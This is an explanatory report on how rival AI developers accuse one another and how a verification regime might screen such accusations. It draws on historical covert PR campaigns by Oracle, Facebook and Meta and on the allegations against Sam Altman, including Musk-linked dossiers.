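# Accusations between rival AI developers: incentives, cases, law and screening

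## Why a rival's accusation is both useful and suspect

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public safety promises, such as to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to stop work if a model crosses some risk threshold. When one company breaks such a promise, its competitors may be the outsiders best able to notice, but they also stand to gain if others believe the accusation. A *rival-sourced allegation* is a claim of wrongdoing that a competitor of the accused makes, pays for, solicits or knowingly spreads. A *verification regime* is the set of rules and bodies that parties to shared commitments use to check that the others keep them. Anyone who designs one has to decide how to handle rival-sourced allegations.

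Suppose developer A has published a commitment to test every new model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons. An engineer at A then tells an acquaintance at developer B that A released its latest model without running the test.

B can report this to a regulator. A regulator with the power to demand A's test records can settle the matter, which B cannot. Reporting also benefits B, because A has to spend weeks answering questions and may have to withdraw a product, while B has to do very little. B can instead ask the engineer for documents, which would turn hearsay into evidence. But a file on A's testing also shows how well A's model performs and perhaps what A plans to release next, and B may want that information more than the proof. Briefing a journalist is quicker than either. B chooses the day and keeps its name out of the story, and A's customers read it before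 anyone has looked at a test record. B can also stay silent, which keeps the engineer available as a source and spares B any questions about its own testing. Silence helps the public least, and nobody outside B will know that B chose it.

The engineer is an *insider*, meaning a current or former employee, contractor or director with first-hand knowledge of the accused organisation. *Whistleblowing* is an insider's report of suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, such as a regulator, a board or the public. If she gives confidential information to B, that is a *leak to a competitor*, whatever her motive, and trade-secret law limits what she may pass on and what B may do with it.

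She may have had reasons to avoid the official route. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine leading AI developers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and even the best policies scored at or near zero on matters such as standards of investigation. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that between 57% and 67% had suffered retaliation. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last report to an outsider. A competitor can offer a frightened engineer a job, which a regulator cannot, but the prospect of that job also gives her a reason to tell B what it would like to hear.

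### Four acts

"Accusing a rival" can mean at least four things, and they deserve different treatment.

A developer solicits an insider when it seeks out a claim from them. In the example, the engineer spoke first, so B has solicited nothing until it asks her for documents. Recruitment makes this boundary hard to enforce, since an interviewer who asks a candidate from A how A tests its models may be checking the candidate's competence or looking for a claim against A. Solicitation can bring out a true story that nobody would otherwise have told, but it can also reward an insider for embellishing.

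When B amplifies an unverified claim, it repeats what the engineer said without checking it. B adds its reach and technical reputation, but no new information. A reporter who hears the story from the engineer and then from somebody at B may count two sources when there is only one.

A rival's motive matters much less when it bases an accusation on evidence it gathered itself and others can check. Suppose B's researchers buy ordinary access to A's model, run a biological-weapons test on it and give an independent laboratory the method and results. B has the same motive as before, but the laboratory can repeat the work. A bad result would show that the model is dangerous, but not that A skipped the test, because A might have run it, seen the same result and released the model anyway.

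Finally, a company may accuse a rival to distract from its own breach. Perhaps B skipped the same test and wants the regulator to look at A first. Because this kind of accusation is defined by its purpose, it can take the form of any of the others, and the claim against A can be true. An accused company can easily allege such a purpose, even though it is hard to prove. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI for allegedly luring away engineers to get at xAI's source code, OpenAI moved in October 2025 to dismiss the suit. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI War With OpenAI Explained As Rift Intensifies* reports that OpenAI called the allegations baseless and argued that xAI was trying to shift attention from its internal difficulties, above all its loss of staff. This is a defendant's argument rather than a court's finding, and it has no bearing on whether any engineer copied a file.

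### Truth, motive and lawfulness

Any of these accusations raises the questions of whether it is true, why the accuser made it, and whether the accuser or its source obtained the information lawfully. People regularly answer one of these questions and assume they have answered another.

A bad motive does not make a claim false. Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers, all of whom had reported successfully. They judged that at least 87% acted at least partly for moral reasons, but money also played some part in 27% of the cases. Harry Markopolos, one of the few who were clearly not insiders, was a financial analyst whose employer had wanted a product to match Bernard Madoff's investment returns. That gave him a commercial reason to examine the returns, and he correctly worked out that they had to be fraudulent.

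This should not reassure us much. Beri and Baker point out that their sample leaves out failed reports and leans towards famous cases, so it cannot yield a *base rate*, the share of allegations of a given kind that turn out to be true. The sample also tells us little about companies that complain about their competitors, because at least 90% of it was insiders and such companies seldom appear on lists of whistleblowers.

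Whether B obtained its evidence lawfully is also a separate question from whether the evidence is true, since B can receive a stolen test log that is genuine or lawfully hear a rumour that is false. How B got the log determines what a court may do to B and to the engineer. It bears on truth only indirectly, for instance when someone has handed over three pages of a forty-page record and nobody can check the rest.

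A dispute about revenue shows why an accuser's motive doesn't determine whether the accusation is true. In June 2026 Reuters reported, in The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, that OpenAI had told investors and employees that Anthropic's accounting overstated its revenue by billions of dollars. The two companies largely agree on the facts. Anthropic books everything that customers pay and later passes part of it to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI reports what remains after it has paid Microsoft. Anthropic replied that it is the principal in these sales and follows established practice. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, raised the matter internally to reassure staff whom Anthropic's growth had demoralised. That may well have been her motive, but an accountant with the contracts could determine which treatment is correct without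 knowing it.

An accuser's motive still deserves some attention because the accuser chooses what to leave out and when to speak. Knowing what it wants helps an investigator guess what it left out. Motive is therefore relevant to *screening*, the process of deciding which allegations to investigate, in what order and with what consequences.

### What rivals know and what they want

Competitors have the skill to recognise a breach. If developer B needs a month to test a model properly for biological-weapons risks, and developer A releases a model a week after finishing it, B's engineers will wonder whether A tested it properly, when most reporters would not.

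Rival developers also share people. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and The Indian Express' *How Anthropic leapfrogged arch rival OpenAI to a near-$1 trillion valuation* describes a small circle of scientists who mostly studied under the same mentors and kept recruiting from each other's labs. The two companies also share suppliers, including some of the banks they had to use as both prepared to go public in 2026. According to the Reuters report, executives on both sides pressed their advisers for insight into the other's plans, and some banks put up internal barriers between their deal teams.

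News travels quickly through a network like this. Reuters was told that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard rumours in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and immediately ordered a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. The rumours were right about the project but a poor guide to its timing, since Anthropic did not launch Claude until some months afterwards. Secondhand knowledge of a rival is often right about the main fact but unreliable on the detail that prompts someone to act.

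And much of what matters for safety never reaches the network. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a sequence in which a model moves from sealed research environments to employees and then to outside customers, with a safety review before each step. If OpenAI skipped the review before giving a model to its employees, customers would see no difference, and Anthropic probably would not either unless somebody told it.

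Rivals' motives are plainer. Reuters reported that OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of around $1 trillion, and Anthropic announced its confidential filing with US regulators on 1 June, a week before OpenAI announced its own. A story about a skipped test does more damage in the weeks before a share sale than at almost any other time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also has a personal history with OpenAI, which he left in 2020 over its approach to safety. In early 2026 Altman called Anthropic's advertisements "deceptive", and Amodei accused Altman of exploiting Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. These interests and grievances can distort an accusation even when nobody lies. People who left a company because they thought it careless will find a report of carelessness there easy to believe, and may check it less than they should.

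Safety work also costs money. In August 2026, OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company that bears such a cost has a fair grievance against a competitor that does not, but it also has a commercial reason to suspect that competitor, whether or not the suspicion is sound.

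### The promises that a developer can break

A developer can be accused of breaking a commitment only if it has made one, and existing commitments vary in detail. The most detailed are the companies' own safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous abilities a developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute assessed, five have published a framework (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and four have not (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral).

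California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so skipping a promised test can violate state law as well as the company's own commitment. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are part of the same wave of state legislation. A developer can still revise its framework, as OpenAI set out to do in August 2026, so an accuser has to say which version the developer broke.

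On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and answer to an independent committee of its board. But the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms in part as "police yourselves". Two signatories could run quite different tests and accuse each other of falling short, and the accord would provide no way to decide between them.

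More seriously, the companies have weakened or added conditions to several of the strongest promises in their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. The institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its pause commitments. They also complained that few thresholds are quantitative, which leaves much room to argue about whether anyone has crossed one.

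These judgments come from a critic that campaigns on AI risk. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies report about themselves. Still, the change is in the same direction at all four companies.

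Conditional pledges give a developer more to gain from accusing a rival. If developer B may relax its safeguards when competitors do not apply similar ones, then persuading people that developer A skipped a test not only embarrasses A but also gives B a justification for skipping the test too. B does not have to publish the claim, since it can cite A's conduct when its own board asks why the safeguard has gone. But B also has a legitimate reason to ask what A is doing, because a conditional pledge only works if B can find out.

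Since the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, OpenAI has paused some of its training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Both companies slowed down without waiting for an agreement that bound the others. This is better conduct than the wording of their pledges suggested, though the evidence for it comes mostly from the companies themselves.

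*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI labs to agree on limits to the intelligence of future systems, with safeguards before each increase. OpenAI proposed to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that labs can hardly compare their perplexity figures, and outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published. OpenAI also said that it had paused at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Until an independent party can tell OpenAI whether they do, it will find it hard to turn away a rival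 lab's engineer who is willing to talk.

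## Covert campaigns against rivals by Oracle, Facebook and Meta

A company can accuse a rival without putting its name to the accusation by paying someone else to make it. Oracle did this to Microsoft and its allies in 1999 and 2000, Facebook did it to Google in 2011, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, did it to TikTok in 2022. Facebook also used a hired firm against a coalition of its critics in 2017 and 2018. American railroads ran a similar publicity campaign against truckers around 1950. Journalists documented the Oracle, Facebook and Meta cases in unusual detail, and the companies answered on the record, so readers can check what each sponsor did and, for the most part, whether the claims were true.

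### Oracle and the groups that defended Microsoft

In 1999 the US government and 19 states were suing Microsoft for abusing its monopoly in personal computer operating systems. On 2 June, the day the trial resumed for its last month of testimony, full-page advertisements appeared in The New York Times and The Washington Post. Each was a letter from 240 academics, who argued that antitrust prosecutions harm consumers. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank in Oakland, California, had placed the advertisements and presented them as independent opinion. The government's lead lawyer brought them up in court the next day.

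Oracle sold database software and was one of Microsoft's bitterest competitors. That same month, it hired a Washington detective firm, Investigative Group International (IGI), to look into the institute, according to *Oracle Hired a Detective Agency To Investigate Microsoft’s Allies*, a copy of a New York Times report from the advocacy group FreedomWorks.

In September, Brinkley (1999) reported in The New York Times article *'Unbiased' Ads for Microsoft Came at a Price* that Microsoft had paid for the advertisements. The article drew on internal documents from the institute, including a bill for $153,868.67 that its president, David Theroux, had sent to a Microsoft policy lawyer for the full cost of the advertisements and his own travel to Washington. Theroux had maintained that the money came from the institute's general funds, and that Microsoft was one of 2,000 members and paid about $10,000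 a year. According to the institute's accounts, Microsoft contributed $203,217 that year, more than any other outside donor. Theroux conceded that Microsoft had paid for the advertisements when Brinkley asked about the bill, and Microsoft also acknowledged it.

Oracle's central claim was therefore true, but its spokesmen stretched it by calling the institute a *front*, meaning a group that presents itself as independent while acting for an undisclosed sponsor. That is a fair description of the advertisements but a poor one of the institute, which was 14 years old and had opposed antitrust law long before Microsoft gave it anything. Theroux put Microsoft's share at about 8% of a $2 million budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pro-Microsoft Ads Were Funded by Software Giant* (1999). The institute later protested in a letter to the paper, *Nothing Underhanded About Microsoft Support*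 (1999), that it had announced this level of support at its June news conference. Even if it had, readers who knew that Microsoft was one donor among many would not have known that it paid for the advertisements.

Oracle also targeted two other groups. The National Taxpayers Union had published a study blaming the antitrust case for losses in state pension funds, and The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2000 that Microsoft had given the group money. The Association for Competitive Technology was a trade group that Microsoft funded heavily, and the attempt to obtain its rubbish exposed the operation.

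Bridis (2000) reported the attempt to buy the association's rubbish in *Police Probe Attempt to Buy Garbage Linked to Microsoft*, an article for The Wall Street Journal. On the evening of 1 June 2000, a woman offered two cleaners in the association's building $50 to $60 each for the rubbish, and they refused. She returned five days later and offered them $500 each, plus $200 for their supervisor, and they refused again. She had asked them to take the bags to Upstream Technologies, a company on the same floor. Bridis found no evidence that it existed as a corporation. Its telephone logs listed only five outgoing calls for all of May, none longer than 48 seconds. But a man named Robert Walters had filled in the credit application for the office, and an earlier newspaper article had linked a man of that name to IGI. Police thought the offer to buy rubbish probably broke no law.

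Oracle (2000) admitted on 27 June that it had hired IGI to examine the institute and the taxpayers' union. It said it had insisted on legal methods but had not told IGI how to gather information. It argued that undisclosed fronts could have influenced one of the most important antitrust cases in American history. Simpson and Bridis, in *Oracle admits it hired agency to investigate allies of Microsoft*, reported that Walters, the project's leader, had resigned the previous Friday. People familiar with Chlopak, Leonard, Schechter & Associates, a Washington public-relations agency, told them that Oracle had hired it to pass damaging material about Microsoft's allies to the press. Two groups reported stolen laptops, but nobody had established a connection with Oracle or IGI, and Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, denied that there was one.

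Ellison defended the operation the next day at a news conference that Oracle had called to launch new products. Kleinbard (2000), in *Oracle CEO rips into Gates*, reported that Ellison had authorised an investigation of Microsoft's covert funding but claimed never to have heard of IGI until that Tuesday, which the reporters present found very hard to believe. He told the reporters that exposing such things was their job, and offered to send all of Oracle's rubbish to Microsoft's headquarters. In an Associated Press interview, which the advocacy group FreedomWorks reposted as *In AP Interview, Oracle CEO Larry Ellison defends Microsoft probe*, he was comfortable with Oracle having leaked its findings to selected outlets for more than a year. "We were just doing investigative reporting," he said. He guessed that the operation had cost less than $100,000, which is less than Microsoft had paid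 for the advertisements.

One difference from investigative reporting is that reporters sign their stories. Brinkley told readers that the institute's documents came from a Microsoft adversary in the computer industry who refused to be identified further. The Times never said whether this was Oracle. His description warned readers that the source had an interest, but did not tell them enough to ask what the source itself was funding. Once Oracle had come forward, Microsoft responded that Oracle had supported several groups that attacked Microsoft, and named four of them.

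### Facebook and Google's Social Circle

In May 2011 John Mercurio of Burson-Marsteller, one of the largest public-relations firms, e-mailed Christopher Soghoian, a blogger and privacy researcher, to propose an opinion piece on "Google's sweeping violations of user privacy". Mercurio offered to draft it and help place it in The Washington Post, Politico or a similar outlet. Vator (2011) printed part of the e-mail. Mercurio's colleague Jim Goldman pitched the same subject to USA Today.

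Burson attacked Social Circle, an obscure Google feature that used people's Google contacts and the public links between their accounts to work out who they might know. It told reporters that Google had designed the feature to "scrape private data and build deeply personal dossiers on millions of users", according to The Week's *Facebook's 'scummy' scheme to hurt Google*.

Soghoian asked who the client was. When Mercurio would not tell him, Soghoian turned the offer down and published the exchange. USA Today examined Goldman's claims, found his pitch "largely untrue", and ran an article about the campaign instead of the one he wanted, according to a copy of the article in Consumer Watchdog's *Google Deflects PR Firm’s Attack of Gmail Privacy*. People suspected Apple or Microsoft until Lyons's *Facebook Busted in Clumsy Smear Attempt on Google* identified the client as Facebook. Nine days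 passed between Mercurio's e-mail and the Associated Press account, Ortutay's *Facebook-Google rivalry intensifies with PR fiasco* (2011).

Facebook denied intending a smear. It said it had wanted third parties to verify that people had not approved of Google's use of information from their accounts on Facebook and other services. Danny Sullivan, a journalist who had covered the feature since its launch, examined the claim in Search Engine Land's *Examining Facebook’s “Smear Campaign” Concerns About Google Social Circles*. He found that Google worked out people's connections from its own services and from public pages, and used outside accounts only after a user had linked one to a Google profile. He found no Facebook content in the search results. He was puzzled that one Google page listed public Facebook profiles as sources, but Facebook had made those profiles public.

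Checks supported only a smaller complaint about consent, not the story of secret dossiers. Sullivan agreed that Google should provide an "off" button for the feature. When USA Today asked 26 avid Gmail users about the feature, only two had even vaguely heard of it, and 14 said they would disable it if they could.

A reporter who knew that Facebook was the client would have approached the pitch differently. Facebook did not let its users export their contacts directly to Google, which was rumoured to be about to launch a social network. Facebook therefore had a commercial reason to keep Google away from Facebook users' connections, regardless of the effect on privacy. Because Facebook's name was not attached, a dispute over control of valuable data looked like a consumer complaint.

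The Los Angeles Times' *Burson-Marsteller says it shouldn’t have pitched negative Google stories secretly for Facebook* (2011) printed Burson's statement, which gave Facebook's reason for secrecy. Facebook had argued that it was only bringing public information to light, and that any news organisation could check that information. This argument has some merit, since USA Today did check. But a "sweeping violation" is a judgement about the facts, which nobody can look up in a public record. And Facebook had chosen whose record the press should examine while its own privacy record was also under scrutiny.

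Burson conceded that the assignment broke its policies and that it should have declined the work. According to PR Daily's *In wake of Facebook fiasco, B-M pledges to retrain PR pros involved*, the firm kept Mercurio and Goldman and retrained them. Facebook said it should have presented the issues "in a serious and transparent way", and the two companies stopped working together.

### Definers and George Soros

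Veterans of Republican presidential campaigns founded Definers Public Affairs, which applied the methods of political campaigns to corporate public relations. Nonprofit Quarterly, quoting a New York Times investigation, reported that Facebook first hired the firm to monitor news about Facebook and expanded the relationship in October 2017, when it was under scrutiny over Russian agents' use of its platform. Tim Miller, who had started the firm's Silicon Valley branch, said in an interview that a maturing technology company should want positive content about itself and "negative content" about its competitor.

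How far Definers did this for Facebook is in dispute. In the statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *George Soros' foundation blasts "Facebook’s smear campaign"*, Facebook denied that it had ever asked Definers to write or pay for articles on its behalf, or to spread misinformation. It did acknowledge what Definers had done about Freedom from Facebook, a coalition of progressive groups that wanted the Federal Trade Commission to split Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger off from the company. Definers had encouraged reporters to look into the coalition's funding, and had steered them towards the financier and philanthropist George Soros. Facebook gave almost the same justification as Ellison had given in 2000. It wanted to show that a campaign claiming to be spontaneous had the support of a well-known critic. (OpenAI has since made claims of a similar kind about some of its own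 critics.)

The evidence behind the Soros story was weaker than the evidence behind Oracle's. Brinkley had an invoice to Microsoft for the advertisement in question, and Definers offered nothing comparable in its defence. Definers said that its document was entirely factual and relied on public records, including one organiser's statement about receiving money from Soros's foundation. In June 2018 PJ Media (2018), a conservative site, had listed five groups in the coalition and written that the foundation funded all of them at least in part. There is no evidence that Definers placed that article. A shared donor does not show that the donor started the campaign, paid for it or directed it.

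Naming Soros also mattered because he is a frequent target of antisemitic conspiracy theories (Fleishman, 2018, *Facebook Fires PR Firm That Tried Linking the Social Network's Opponents*). The head of Color of Change, a civil rights group that had been pressing Facebook, told Democracy Now! (2018) that journalists had increasingly been asking whether Soros had donated to it. He said that attacks on the group's website and threats against him had grown over the same months, and that the group had to hire security experts. The timing does not establish that Definers caused the threats. But even an accurate statement about who funds a group can do damage regardless of whether the group is right.

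The Times published its investigation in November 2018, and Facebook dropped Definers at once. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he had learned of the relationship from the newspaper and that someone on the communications team had hired the firm (Fortune, 2018). Elliot Schrage, the longtime head of communications, took the blame and left the company (Associated Press, 2022).

### Meta and TikTok

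By 2022 TikTok was drawing young users away from Facebook. In *Facebook paid Republican strategy firm to malign TikTok*, Lorenz and Harwell (2022) reported in The Washington Post that Meta was paying Targeted Victory, one of the biggest Republican consulting firms, to turn the public against TikTok. They had obtained internal e-mails, one of which said the firm should "get the message out" that Meta was the current punching bag but TikTok was the real threat (quoted in TheWrap's *Facebook Paid Right-Leaning Consulting Firm to Stoke Public Fears About Rival TikTok*).

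The firm placed opinion pieces and letters to the editor in regional newspapers, and its operatives promoted stories without disclosing whom they worked for. A letter in The Denver Post warned about TikTok's effects on children's mental health and privacy. Staff also shared a document called "Bad TikTok Clips", which linked to local news reports that blamed TikTok for dangerous teenage crazes. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), which carried The Washington Post's report, the firm encouraged local operatives to promote these alleged crazes in their own areas to put pressure on lawmakers. It pushed stories about "devious licks", a craze for vandalising school property, in four states and Washington, DC.

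Targeted Victory also alerted officials and journalists to a supposed "slap a teacher" challenge on TikTok. An investigator for the podcast *Reply All* traced the challenge to Facebook, the site of Targeted Victory's own client, and could find no videos of it on TikTok, according to an Agence France-Presse report in The Journal. Tubefilter (2022) states that *Reply All* also traced "devious licks", which the firm had blamed on TikTok too, to Facebook, but The Dominion Post (2022), a local newspaper, describes that origin only as likely.

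None of this proves that anyone at Meta or Targeted Victory knew where the rumours had started, but Meta was better placed than almost anyone to find out what people were posting on Facebook. A rival's expertise can make it a valuable accuser only if it uses that expertise.

The campaign's effect is hard to judge. Tubefilter credits the opinion pieces with helping to persuade state attorneys general to join an investigation of TikTok, but the attorneys general had other reasons to look at an app so popular with teenagers. Unlike in 2011 and 2018, Meta did not retreat. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that all platforms, including TikTok, should face scrutiny in line with their growing success, according to the Free Speech Project's *Facebook hires GOP consulting firm in DC area to smear rival TikTok*. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, complained that the Post had mischaracterised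 the firm's work, particularly the people who signed the letters. Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Dirty Tricks Campaign Against TikTok* found many of his objections effectively invalid and noted that he had not disputed the Post's statement that his firm refused to answer specific questions.

### How a hidden sponsor misleads readers

Readers weigh an accusation partly by asking whether the accuser would have made it even if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain Google feature seriously violates privacy. She expects an independent researcher to publish an alarmed article 50% of the time if the charge is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Such an article is ten times as likely if the charge is true, so reading one should raise her odds from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%.

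A competitor looking for material to use against a rival is less selective. If it would commission the article in 90% of the cases where the charge is true and 60% of the cases where it is false, the article is only 1.5 times as likely to appear when the charge is true, and her estimate should rise to about 14%. Her estimate will instead rise to 53% if the competitor persuades a researcher to sign the article and hides its own role.

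Some people care who is paying for a campaign, and others don't. Soghoian wanted to know the client's name before he would consider writing anything. Simon Hakim, an economist who had signed the letter defending Microsoft, told Brinkley that he would not have signed if he had known who was paying. Stan Liebowitz, who co-wrote the institute's book on the case, had not known about Microsoft's payments either, but said that it didn't matter to him. Both reactions are reasonable, but Theroux had not told either man about the payments, and they found out from a newspaper.

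Reporters could check the bill for the advertisements no matter who had leaked it, but an editor can verify little in a letter from a worried reader in Denver, which persuades mainly because of who seems to have written it. The Dominion Post complained that such campaigns make "corporate propaganda look like community concern".

Oracle hid behind others even though its claim was strong, so companies don't do this only when their claims are weak.

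Hiring an outside firm also protects the sponsor's executives. Ellison approved an investigation but said he had not known who was carrying it out, and Zuckerberg said he read about Definers in the newspaper. Whether or not their accounts are true, an executive who hires an outside firm can seek a result without knowing how the firm gets it. A rule for AI developers that applied only to accusations made in their own names would not have covered any of these campaigns.

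### What happened to the claims after exposure

Once reporters had identified Oracle as the sponsor, they wrote mostly about Oracle. Ellison's product launch turned into a session on detectives and rubbish. A few days later, a column in Computerworld (2000) observed that the press had spent more time on whether Oracle's tactics were ethical than on Microsoft's part in any covert activity. The story was still distorted a quarter of a century later, when Fortune (2026) recalled that Ellison had hired investigators to dig through Microsoft's trash. The bags in the reported incident belonged to a trade association, and Ellison's complaint was that Microsoft was secretly paying for such groups.

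Facebook's complaint against Google fared worse than Oracle's, largely because of timing. Brinkley's article about the advertisements had been in print for nine months before Oracle's role became known, and by then Microsoft had confirmed the facts. Burson's campaign collapsed before any major outlet had run the story it was pitching. Ortutay noted that Facebook ended up answering questions about its own secrecy instead of prompting stories about Google. Some writers did defend the substance of the complaint. Newser's *Facebook's Google Smear Campaign a Bust, but Questions Valid* (2011) summarised an argument by Lauren Indvik of Mashable that Google's social search revealed a troubling amount even about careful users. But most people who heard about the missing "off" button would have heard about it in a story about Facebook's dishonesty.

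The reporters are not to blame for this. A large company secretly paying to plant stories is news, and in the TikTok case it mattered more than the rumours the firm was spreading. The public loses out only when the sponsor had a real point, as Oracle did and, to a small extent, Facebook did in 2011. A company with a sound complaint against a rival therefore has a selfish as well as an ethical reason to make it openly.

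That reason evidently did not deter Facebook, which reporters caught running covert campaigns in 2011, 2018 and 2022. The penalties were light. Burson lost a client and Definers lost a contract, but Facebook kept hiring similar firms. Oracle even joined the Association for Competitive Technology some years later, as eWeek noted.

There may also have been many more campaigns that nobody discovered. These four came out because an investigator put his name on a credit application, a blogger published his e-mail, and reporters at two newspapers investigated how Facebook and Meta used outside firms. If IGI's agent had left the rubbish alone, Oracle might never have had to admit anything, and its leaks would have looked like a complete success. Because the known campaigns are the ones that failed to stay secret, they don't show that covert accusations usually backfire.

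## Musk, OpenAI and the allegations against Sam Altman

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has faced two largely unrelated sets of accusations. In 2023 senior people at OpenAI complained that he was not honest with them or with its board. Separately, intermediaries connected to Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, spread unsubstantiated claims about Altman's personal life. On 6 April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that covered both. OpenAI responded the same day by asking two state attorneys general to investigate Musk.

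### What the insiders alleged

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, compiled secret memos about Altman's conduct and began to rally other directors against him. The board fired Altman that November, saying he had not been "consistently candid", and reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

For years people in Silicon Valley wondered what Sutskever had found. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that the memos describe many smaller episodes rather than a single decisive revelation. Together, these episodes convinced Sutskever and others that they could not trust Altman with such a powerful technology.

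The episodes the two reporters collected vary widely in seriousness. Colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a champion table-tennis player and then turning out to be one of the worst in the office. (Altman says he was probably joking.) Others alleged that he had deceived directors and executives about the safety testing a product required. An earlier Atlantic article, summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. It reported that Altman had not been forthcoming with the board about several matters, including a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. The two accounts support each other, although both quote the same remark by Sutskever and may share some sources.

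The claim about safety testing matters most for a verification regime, because an investigator could compare what Altman told the board with the approval records. A pattern of small deceptions is harder to verify, because the conclusion depends on which episodes someone chose to include. Farrow and Marantz addressed this problem by interviewing more than 100 people and putting the claims to Altman in more than a dozen conversations.

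Sometimes the two sides agreed that something had happened but disagreed about its importance. Farrow said that OpenAI's leaders had once considered a plan to make China, Russia and the United States bid against each other for its future technology, and that some employees threatened to resign over it. OpenAI, which never carried out the plan, replied that it was one of many ideas it had considered for a time.

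### Notes by people who became competitors

The investigation also drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while leading safety work at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that Amodei now runs Anthropic and that Sutskever has also left to start an AI company. A reader who looked only at their current jobs might see all the insiders' allegations as complaints from two rivals.

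Amodei had no competing company when he wrote his notes, so they were not a competitor's accusations, but he did have a quarrel with Altman. Farrow described a meeting at which Altman accused Amodei and his sister, who also worked at OpenAI, of working against him, and named another executive as his source. When they called that executive in, he denied saying it, and Altman then denied having attributed it to him. This account comes from someone who was present. If it is accurate, it is an example of the behaviour that the insiders complained about, but it also shows that Amodei had a personal reason to record Altman's faults more carefully than his merits.

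Amodei's current job is more relevant to how the notes are used now. They became public while both companies were preparing to sell shares. An investigator would want the complete notes instead of extracts, the original files with their dates, and the messages that other people at the meetings sent at the time. A note that Amodei wrote on the day of a conversation is also stronger evidence than anything he might add from memory today, because only what he adds now could reflect Anthropic's interests.

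Ignoring accusations from anyone who works for a competitor would avoid these difficulties, but it would also discard much of the best evidence from former employees about what happened before they left. Unhappy senior researchers in this industry often leave to start or join a competitor, and they are among the people most likely to have kept notes.

### The dossiers from Musk's intermediaries

Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating ‘Attacks’* quotes the New Yorker's main finding about Musk, that intermediaries directly connected to him had circulated "dozens of pages of detailed opposition research" about Altman and that Musk had paid at least one of them. The material reflected extensive surveillance, and one intermediary claimed that somebody was tracking Altman's flights. Farrow spent months investigating the personal allegations and found no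 evidence for the most persistent of them. Musk declined his interview request, but other intermediaries of Musk's responded during fact-checking.

The claims had spread well beyond the dossiers. Farrow received close to a dozen calls about them from government officials, investment firms and competitors, and he found that many people in the industry treated them as common knowledge. If the callers had all heard the same rumour, the number of callers was not further evidence that it was true.

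Farrow also heard from a great many people that Altman had misled them, and he did treat that as evidence. These sources, by contrast, were mostly describing their own dealings with Altman, and some had written them down years earlier. When people have each seen something for themselves, their agreement is informative even if several of them dislike the accused.

The intermediaries were therefore a poor source. They had an interest in harming Altman, and they had no special knowledge of what they alleged, since running an AI company gives no insight into another executive's private life.

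### Two letters to attorneys general

Meta had meanwhile opposed OpenAI under its own name. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a business that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it planned to restructure so that it could raise money more easily. On 12 December Meta wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, urging him to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Meta argued that the change would let start-ups enjoy the advantages of nonprofit status until they were about to become profitable, with "seismic implications for Silicon Valley", according to Reuters' *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* (2024).

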